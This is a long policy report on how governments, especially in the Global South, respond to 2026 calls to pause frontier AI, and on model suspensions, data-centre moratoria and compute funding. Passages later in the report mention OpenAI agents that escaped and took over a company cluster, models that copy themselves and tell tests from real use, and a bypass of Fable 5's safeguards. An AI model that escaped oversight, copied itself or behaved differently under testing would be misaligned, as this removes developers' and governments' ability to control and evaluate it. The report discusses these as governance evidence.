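India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the fourth in a series that began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley. It was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) by the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries. Visitors saw farm robots, drones and diagnostic tools, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*.

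UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised India for hosting the AI Impact Summit and said that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries", according to Digital Watch's *India hosts AI Impact Summit as UN chief urges shared AI rules*. His remark was about who decides, so a government could agree with him and still want faster development.

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay on pacing, the Press Trust of India quoted sources in the IT ministry who saw "no reason" to pause the country's AI research because India isn't at the frontier. "The issue is coming up with frontier models," they said. They also said the government was concerned about AI safety and that incidents already had to be reported, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

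Kumari attributes the statement to the ministry itself in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. But unnamed sources can't commit a government to a position, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has reportedly spoken about regulation rather than a pause.

The sources also did not address what the industry had asked for. The appeals of 2026 concerned only the most capable models, so India could support a halt at OpenAI or Anthropic and still continue all its current projects. The remark that frontier models are "the issue" is compatible with supporting such a halt, but it doesn't express support for one.

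The quotation in CNA's headline can mislead in a similar way. It comes from Ravi Venkatesan, who founded an Indian research institute and doesn't speak for the government. He said that slowing the *adoption* of AI is neither feasible nor desirable for India, where most workers risk getting too little of it. Adoption could continue during a pause on training, since a hospital, for example, can adopt today's models for years without anyone training a stronger one.

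India has moved towards regulating AI at home. In 2023 Vaishnaw told parliament that the government wasn't considering a law on AI. On 8 October 2026 he promised a consultation paper within a month, covering AI safety, deepfakes, harm to users and a "human-first" approach, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). On 24 October the newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that consultations would begin in the coming weeks. Officials are also tightening the rules on how quickly companies must report AI-related cyber incidents and what they must disclose, according to Kumari. None of these plans, as reported, would limit training.

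### Brazil, Kenya and South Africa

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that a handful of technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. He said it would be "an unforgivable historical omission" not to regulate these companies and AI. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), a Xinhua report, also quotes Trump telling the same debate that the United States would "encourage it, not rein it in".

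Lula's complaint overlaps with the case for pacing, whose advocates think competition prevents companies from slowing down. But he called for regulation, which need not slow them down. Brazil could, for example, make companies label deepfakes and pay for the news articles they train on without delaying any model. Brazil's grade on pacing is therefore "declines".

Presidents William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa were the only African leaders among the first signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call. The text published by Finland's president reflects the concerns of poorer countries. The signatories promised to address the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and wanted every region to have its own scientific capacity.

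Kenya and South Africa are graded "declines" on pacing, as are Canada and Norway, because the joint call for stronger AI safeguards "does not outrightly suggest an AI slow down", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Nick Moes of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, welcomed the range of governments involved but said they would have to commit money and diplomatic effort, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026).

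Kenya's special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, also co-signed an appeal by The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, for governments to regulate AI in the public interest. He wrote that this can't be left to "markets alone, voluntary self-regulation, or narrow geopolitical competition", according to KBC's *Experts, leaders demand urgent governments action to prevent AI crisis*. He wrote this on social media to explain his own signature, so it doesn't commit Kenya, but it is in line with Ruto's statements.

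On the day of the Finnish–Norwegian call, Brazil and Kenya joined Canada and the EU in a Partnership for Multilateralism, a platform for middle powers that want to defend international law and the UN Charter, according to Global Dispatches' *Some Quick Thoughts on Trump’s UN Speech and UNGA Thus Far*. The partnership isn't specific to AI, but it could help its members agree on a common position, since Brazil wasn't among the call's first signatories.

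### BRICS, the Group of 77 and the African Union

BRICS is a group of 11 emerging economies, including Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt and Ethiopia. Its leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September 2026 and unanimously adopted a 140-point declaration on the first day, according to *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026) on the Indian news site Ummid.

BRICS leaders wanted wider access to AI "while ensuring its safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability", according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They also agreed to work towards "a sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) describes plans to use AI in power grids, factories and finance. The reported passages mention risks several times but don't propose slower development.

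In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, the journalist Mithun MK (2026) argued that the leaders had missed their chance by treating safety as one desirable outcome among many while the companies' own heads were calling development reckless. This is a little unfair, because Amodei published his essay on the day the leaders adopted their text. But they had known about OpenAI's escaped agents for seven weeks and could have addressed the danger without waiting for Amodei. MK wanted India to propose a temporary, verifiable pause, with capability thresholds that would trigger further tests or a halt. At the summit, Xi Jinping instead proposed cooperation on open-source AI.

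The Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries at the UN, usually negotiates with China. In a statement to the UN, the G77 said AI brings "significant opportunities and profound risks". The risk it specified was that AI could deepen inequality, which it thought would depend partly on whether developing countries help write the rules. In January 2026, the group's representative welcomed the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance (*Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026).

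In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026), the South Centre urged governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource. A country could then charge foreign companies for its citizens' data or withhold it. That might make some training more expensive, but a developer with enough data from elsewhere could continue training.

The African Union endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, before the 2026 appeals. The strategy covers adoption, skills, investment and measures against risks, and doesn't propose halting frontier training. A non-exhaustive search found no statement by the African Union, Indonesia or Nigeria on the 2026 appeals. Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and so accepted its description of the danger.

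### Would a cap freeze the present order?

For poor countries, the case against a pause starts with how little they have gained from AI so far. Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India told CNA that for much of the Global South the pressing question is how to use AI in farming, schools and public services, where adoption is uneven. In July two coalitions of civil society groups told the UN that American and Chinese corporations control "over 90%" of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

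If governments then banned anything stronger than today's models, the companies that own those models would keep their customers and income, and a newcomer could never overtake them. Countries that had contributed nothing to the danger would have to stay dependent for it to be removed. MK, who supports a pause, takes this objection seriously and warned that a pause must not become "a device for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead". The officials quoted above complain about unequal access and concentrated power, but none of them has turned those complaints into this argument against a cap.

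India's own figures help to test the argument. By July 2026 the government had approved 237 projects under the IndiaAI Mission, its national programme, and allocated 9.3 million GPU hours, Kumari reported. A GPU hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. If each chip sustains 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier example of a large cluster, the whole allocation comes to:

9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

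A developer given all of it to train one model would reach a little over half of GPT-4's estimated training compute. The example cluster of 100,000 chips would do the same work in less than four days.

A cap of 10²⁶ operations would let an Indian developer use eight times the country's entire allocation on one model. India could catch up to the cap while the leaders could not exceed it. A cap of 10²⁵ would leave much less room and might stop an ambitious Indian project within a few years.

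So a cap wouldn't lock in the current ranking in AI training unless governments set it very low. The objection is stronger for other reasons. A training cap doesn't give anyone the chips needed to run a model for millions of users, so countries without data centres would still have to rent them. Venkatesan pointed out that India imports its frontier AI, so a halt in California would also delay the next models Indian companies could buy. The delay would do harm, but less to a country that is still adopting the current generation.

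Restrictions on chip exports would hold poorer countries back much more than a cap on training compute that applied to everyone. The Biden administration's abandoned rule on chip exports would have limited India's imports and left American companies free to train models of any size. A government worried about a permanent hierarchy among countries has more reason to object to a rule like that than to a universal cap.

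Venkatesan also argued against restraint by India alone. "Domestic restraint would not stop global firms deploying AI to Indian customers," he told CNA, and it would only keep Indian firms and workers from the gains. He is right, but none of the 2026 appeals had proposed that India act alone.

### The risks for countries with no say

People in countries with no frontier laboratories would also suffer if a model escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon. Their governments have little influence over whether that happens. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report that found 118 countries took part in none of the major international AI governance initiatives, while seven, all developed countries, took part in every one.

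These governments may also be less able to protect themselves. Even Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email. If an agent entered a Kenyan ministry's records, Kenya would probably also depend on the developer to report it. Ruto therefore had a practical reason to sign a call for governments to share reports of serious incidents.

Ruto and Ramaphosa came closest to making this argument officially, because they endorsed both the warning about speed and the request for an institution to check on developers. Lula made part of it when he accused the companies of bypassing the UN. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, was blunter about the race for superintelligence. According to Global Dispatches, he said at an event in New York that "it doesn't matter who 'wins'" and that "we are all screwed."

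A government might want a say in AI governance either to slow the companies down or to obtain a larger share of what they build. Speaking about global institutions in general at the BRICS summit, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that the Global South must move from being a "rule-taker" to a "rule-shaper", according to allAfrica's *BRICS Summit Backs Stronger Global South Voice* (2026). A year earlier, BRICS foreign ministers had asked for AI governance under the UN so that developing countries could take part, according to ITWeb's *BRICS foreign affairs ministers call for inclusive AI governance* (2025). Neither statement indicates what rules these governments would write.

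### Small states

A search of some speeches to the General Assembly and the Security Council found no small state that had asked for a cap on frontier training, even though small states have the least influence over AI companies and could lose a great deal.

Geoffrey Hanley, the acting prime minister of Saint Kitts and Nevis, told the General Assembly that month that "the next great divide between nations must not be digital". He asked for computing power, data, research, skills, energy and investment, and said developing countries shouldn't merely consume technology that others design and govern, according to SKN PULSE's *The Next Great Divide Must Not Be Digital* (2026). He added that his Caribbean country, which has about 50,000 people, "intends to participate".

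Somalia, which does not develop frontier AI, held an elected seat on the UN Security Council when its president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, spoke there in September 2025. He called AI "a modern reality" that was changing how conflicts evolve and how countries keep the peace, according to allAfrica's *Somali President Addresses UN Security Council On Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2025). He described both threats and opportunities but is not reported to have proposed a limit on AI development.

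The small states that signed the September call, including Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Moldova, Bahrain and Singapore, went further than either by supporting an institution through which governments could later agree on limits.

Small states have been much firmer about autonomous weapons. In September 2023 the Caribbean Community, which includes Saint Kitts and Nevis, called for a binding treaty on these weapons that would include prohibitions. Hanley's request for more computing power is consistent with that position, because his government can want AI in its public services and still want to ban weapons that select people to kill.

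### How many governments have addressed a pause

Five members of the Group of 77 signed the September call when it appeared: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Including Brazil, through Lula, and India, through unnamed officials, seven of the group's 134 governments addressed the pace of frontier AI in some form. The number is probably higher, because more leaders endorsed the call by the end of October and others may have raised the subject in speeches.

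Of the seven, only India mentioned a pause, and it was referring only to its own research. The other statements, including the Group of 77's and Hanley's, are about access, skills, data or representation.

| Government | Pause | Pacing | Compute cap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Silent | Silent | Silent | Only unnamed officials have answered |
| Brazil | Silent | Declines | Silent | Lula criticised the race and asked for regulation |
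| Kenya, South Africa | Silent | Declines | Silent | Their leaders signed the September call |
| Indonesia, Nigeria | No grade | No grade | No grade | The search found no statement on the 2026 appeals |

India's grade on a pause would change to "declines" if Vaishnaw repeated his officials' words in public, and to "rejects" only if he argued that the frontier companies shouldn't pause either.

Developing countries don't vote as a bloc on AI. Paraguay, a member of the Group of 77, voted with the United States against the UN's scientific panel on AI. The Caribbean Community called for a treaty on autonomous weapons in September 2023, but three months later India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on them, preferring to keep the subject in the Geneva talks. A resolution on pausing frontier AI would probably divide developing countries too, but none of the Assembly votes on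 AI described in this report has required them to take a position on a pause.

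## Halts governments have ordered, and the computing capacity they fund

Since January 2025, public authorities have restricted access to two AI models and a popular chatbot, and have held up new data centres. None of the orders described here stopped a developer from training a model on the grounds that it might be dangerous. Many of the same governments have paid for computing capacity or made it easier for companies to build it, including the EU, which supports the industry's efforts to slow down.

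### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular firm it needs a licence to export a particular item. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

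The US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Garekar overstated the order's scope in writing that the White House "banned" the models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

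News organisations also disagree about how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, S&P Global (2026) about two and a half, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* roughly three. The counts differ partly because the suspension ended in stages:

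- On 26 June Lutnick freed Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left Fable 5 under the licence requirement.
- On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

The controls lasted 18 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for about 19. The two-week figure applies only to the approved users of Mythos 5, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies.

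The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. The company had an interest in that finding. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He gave no details that would let outsiders weigh that evaluation against Anthropic's finding.

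To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and promised officials earlier access to new models. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A conditional halt on release would work similarly. But no rule had set in advance what would trigger the order or the terms for lifting it, and in his letter of 26 June Lutnick reserved the right to change the restrictions again.

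Anthropic objected that if officials applied the same standard to every company, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody can make a model completely resistant to such tricks. This is a good objection to a rule that demands perfect safeguards, but a weaker one to a rule that acts only on serious failures. In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

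### Whether export law could stop a training run

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

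The legal dispute is whether a model's reply to a prompt "releases" the model's technology. The user never sees the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Officials could answer that a rival can collect enough replies to train a copy. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, treats that argument as a stretch. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

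A training run inside an American data centre is even harder to call an export, because nothing leaves the country. Giving foreign researchers access to the weights, however, probably is a release, according to the essay. The department might therefore be able to take foreign staff off a run, which could slow a laboratory that depends on them, but their American colleagues could still finish it. For two weeks in June the order kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models in their work. That was the closest the order came to slowing development, and nothing suggests that Lutnick intended it.

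Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". On 26 June, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it was not under an order, according to Mayer Brown.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot spread around the world in January 2025, and authorities in several countries restricted it within weeks. On 30 January the Italian data protection authority, which had stopped ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, ordered the Chinese company to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that European law did not apply to it.

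DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea from 15 February until 28 April, on the recommendation of the country's privacy commission. People who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension, and it returned with changes to its privacy terms.

Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices that winter on security grounds, and the Czech Republic barred its use in public administration in July. India's finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices.

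These restrictions rested on privacy law or on a government's control over its own equipment, and DeepSeek could keep training models in China throughout. The company also publishes its models' weights, so people in Italy could still run one on a private computer without sending the company any data. The measures were a reasonable response to the fear that Chinese authorities would read users' conversations, but they would not protect anyone from a model that was dangerous in itself.

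### Pauses on data centres

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid and barred any project from moving forward until the audit was complete. The grid operator, ERCOT, had received requests for over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Abbott cited grid reliability, water and the cost to residents. A Texas law of June 2025 already required users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and accept power cuts in emergencies, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes it as the foundation for the new oversight.

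The same day, ERCOT paused approvals to switch on data centres of that size. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits, with no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. One of the early permits went to SpaceX, the owner of xAI, for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The restart led to reports that the freeze was over, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* notes that no public notice lifting the grid pause had appeared by 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws, according to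 La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

New York acted first, on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused discretionary state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and neighbours. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) gives the length as up to one year, but the order contains no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a one-year moratorium covering data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026).

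By August most US states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centres, as Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reported. Reuters' *Factbox-Authorities restricting data centres amid AI boom* (2026) lists others:

- Voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres permanently in June 2026.
- Amsterdam has barred new ones until at least 2030.
- Ireland's grid operator effectively blocked new connections around Dublin from 2021 to December 2025.
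- Maine's governor vetoed an 18-month moratorium because it made no exception for one project.

These pauses can delay the computing power available for future models, but they don't limit a model's training compute. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 49-megawatt data centre, just under New York's limit, could hold 35,000 chips. At the 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip assumed earlier for a large cluster, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. The developer could also build a larger centre in another state or use an existing one.

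Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 to stop data centre construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). It is the only moratorium proposal described here that is based on the dangers of AI itself, and it had not become law by early December.

### What governments are building

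The US government has mostly helped companies spend their own money. In January 2025 Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank that aimed to "immediately" spend $100 billion on data centres. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* reports that Trump later signed an order to ease federal permits for them. The order also told the Commerce Department to offer support such as loans and grants. The tax law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including chips, in the year they buy it. Abbott's audit shows the limits of this help, since a state can still refuse to connect a data centre to the grid.

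The EU has 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, Ursula von der Leyen said seven much larger gigafactories were planned and the EU was mobilising around €30 billion for them, The Brussels Times reported. She said "tech sovereignty" would need €500 billion or more of investment in chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models.

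The €30 billion is a target that relies partly on private investors. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that the gigafactories had stalled because member states were fighting over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. Under the Commission's original plan of February 2025, each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced chips, as many as the large cluster in the earlier example.

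The other programmes vary greatly in size, and the figures below are mostly from their launch:

- Britain committed up to £2 billion in July 2025 to public computing by 2030, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh and a twentyfold expansion of the capacity reserved for AI research.
- Chinese state investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, in January 2025. Since 2022 a national plan has also steered new data centres towards eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap electricity.
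- India approved about 104 billion rupees, or $1.25 billion, for its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Part of the money subsidises chips for start-ups and researchers.
- South Korea's government and largest companies agreed in October 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, with about 50,000 for public projects.
- In the United Arab Emirates, the state-linked company G42 and American partners announced a campus in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, enough for about 3.6 million chips at 1.4 kilowatts each.
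- Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which planned in 2025 to build about 1.9 gigawatts by 2030.

### Words and acts compared

The table leaves out New York and Texas because a state governor can't state the American position.

| Government | Position on slowing frontier AI | Halt ordered since 2025 | Capacity it funds or supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects a pause and pacing | Licence requirement on two finished models, 12–30 June 2026 | Easier permits, tax relief and possible loans for private data centres |
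| China | Declines pacing, silent on a pause | None published against a model's development | 60-billion-yuan fund, eight data-centre hubs |
| European Union | Backs pacing in part, silent on a pause | None by the Commission, which has not used its power to withdraw a model; Italy restricted DeepSeek | 19 AI factories; seven gigafactories planned at about €30 billion |
| United Kingdom | Declines a pause and pacing | None | Up to £2 billion by 2030 |
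| India | Silent | None on the public; a ministry restricted its own staff | About $1.25 billion |
| South Korea | No grade | None formally; DeepSeek agreed to suspend downloads for ten weeks | About 50,000 chips for public projects |
| United Arab Emirates | Declines pacing, silent on a pause | None | Campus planned at 5 gigawatts |
| Saudi Arabia | No grade | None | About 1.9 gigawatts planned by 2030 |

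A government that warns about AI's dangers while funding data centres contradicts itself only if it also supports a slowdown, and the EU is the only government in the table that does. The American position is consistent, since Trump opposes a slowdown and makes it easier to build data centres. France, which is not in the table, has an inconsistency similar to the EU's. Its foreign minister came close to endorsing pacing at the UN in September 2026, but in February 2025 its president had announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI.

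The EU's two policies can be compatible while European companies are only catching up. A gigafactory would probably do no more than help them catch up, since some American developers already had clusters of 100,000 chips in 2024. The policies would conflict if a European company reached the frontier and the Commission helped it go further.

On the other reading, a state needs capacity to have a say. The June suspension is good evidence for this, because one letter from Washington cut off foreign users and allied governments could only complain. A country with its own models and chips would have lost less. It would also have something to offer in a negotiation, since a promise not to train large models means little from a country that can't train them.

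This argument justifies some capacity, but not an unlimited amount. Britain's AI Security Institute became one of the world's leading testers of frontier models without the chips to train one. When it lost access in September, the problem was American permission, which more chips would not have solved. A government that wants to keep hospitals and power companies supplied during a cut-off needs enough chips to run a good model, perhaps an open one already downloaded, but training a rival to Mythos takes far more chips. Every government can also give the same reason for building, so a programme meant to win a place in negotiations could look to other governments like an attempt to join the race.

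Governments could show which purpose they have in mind by attaching a safety condition to the capacity they fund. Australia could do this with its new data centres, and the EU, as a funder, could write such a condition into a gigafactory contract without amending the AI Act. The reports of the Dublin meeting mention no safety condition, only von der Leyen's promise of a proposal on financing.

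## The points on which governments disagree

Most of the disagreements between governments are about how dangerous frontier AI is, whether a rival would gain if one country slowed down, and whether anyone could check that the others were complying. Governments without frontier developers also ask who would bear the burden of a cap.

### How great is the danger?

Trump has called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax, while Xi Jinping and Li Qiang warn of losing control and Andy Burnham warns of a "dangerous tipping point". Officials disagree partly because they are talking about different dangers. Cyber capability is a model's ability to attack computer systems when told to. Loss of control means a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. A company can limit the harm from cyber capability by choosing its customers carefully, but that does not stop a model from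 misbehaving inside the laboratory.

The American and British governments barely disagree about cyber capability. The Trump administration suspended two models over their cyber capability in June, and the next month its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), joined the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in testing Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model at the time. The test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

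The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run any code on the target. Kimi K3 produced no such attacks, but its safeguards didn't block the attempts.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems when someone directs it to. These numbers don't show that a model could break into a well-run bank, because the simulated network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and it started with access to the network. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months, so a result from July may already understate the danger.

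The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. IFP reports that, as of mid-2025, researchers had measured no significant benefit to novices from AI, though models have since improved on every biology test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The test measured the model's willingness to answer and the detail of its answers, but not their accuracy.

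Governments have much less evidence about loss of control. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that the best models' success rate on simplified self-copying tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though it thought they would be unlikely to succeed in the real world. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led for more than 30 governments, concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in some of them, such as working without supervision. It also found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

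In the July incident, OpenAI's agents also took over one of the company's own computing clusters. Whether this contradicts the February report depends on the definition of loss of control. In the report, the term means a situation with no clear way of regaining control, and OpenAI did regain it. Under a looser definition, which requires only that a model do serious harm nobody asked for, loss of control had already happened. The reported text of China's safety framework also covers loss of control but gives no figure for its likelihood.

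The strongest support for Trump's position is that none of these findings gives a probability of catastrophe. The 10% figure that Ross Douthat put to him in November was industry leaders' opinion, not a measurement. But the same uncertainty doesn't support calling the fear a hoax.

The fear behind the 2026 appeals, that AI will speed up its own development, should be easier to test. IFP cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's own tests suggest that its recent Mythos models have started a faster trend, but Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress independently, had seen no recent speed-up by August 2026. If companies hand most of their research to models over the next two years and Epoch still sees no speed-up, the sceptics will have good evidence. If Epoch does see a speed-up, that will support the employees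 who asked for a way to slow down, though the evidence may come too late to negotiate one.

Governments could also settle more of the argument with evidence if they said in advance what would change their minds. IFP proposes that CAISI set thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated AI research and specify a response to each. For example, a government could commit to act if a model, without instructions, tried to copy itself out of its test environment in more than 1% of runs. Trump, Xi and Burnham have not named any such result in the statements described here.

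### How far ahead is the United States?

The most quoted figure for the gap between American and Chinese models comes from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The figure is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores like chess ratings, and the two models scored 1,503 and 1,464.

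The percentage means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the models would win exactly as often as before, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The difference in points is more useful. Under the usual chess formula, a lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

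The 2.7% gap means that ordinary users could barely tell the models apart, but they could still differ greatly on hard tasks such as hacking or research. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that some companies have adapted their models to do well on Arena.

The state-run newspaper China Daily put the AI gap between China and the US at around 3% in October and called it the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Stanford HAI found a gap of only 0.4% in February 2025, just after DeepSeek released its R1 model, so China Daily's claim is wrong if the two used the same measure.

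Measures in months suit the debate about a pause better. They estimate how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI calculates this with an index that combines many tests. Britain's institute measures only cyber capability and covers open models, which include most of the leading Chinese ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the institute's results. The most recent estimate is in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November.

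| Who measured | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall ability since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber ability of open models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Tom's Hardware | Recent reports on Chinese developers | Up to 9 months |

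Estimates of the gap cluster around six to eight months, but they disagree on whether it is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI found the gap widening while an independent index showed it holding steady, and suggested that the American agency might have a political agenda. The British institute found that the gap in cyber was narrowing. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

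The gap in computing capacity is much larger. IFP puts the American advantage at about ten times, and *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts it at roughly sixteen. The American and Chinese shares of world capacity given earlier, 75% and 15%, imply only five. The estimates may differ partly in whether they count the American chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to IFP, the White House has claimed that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's best chips through a cloud service in Thailand.

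### Would a rival gain if one side slowed?

Both sides of the argument over a pause cite the small gap between the United States and China in AI. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." A country with a lead that short could lose it through one badly timed pause.

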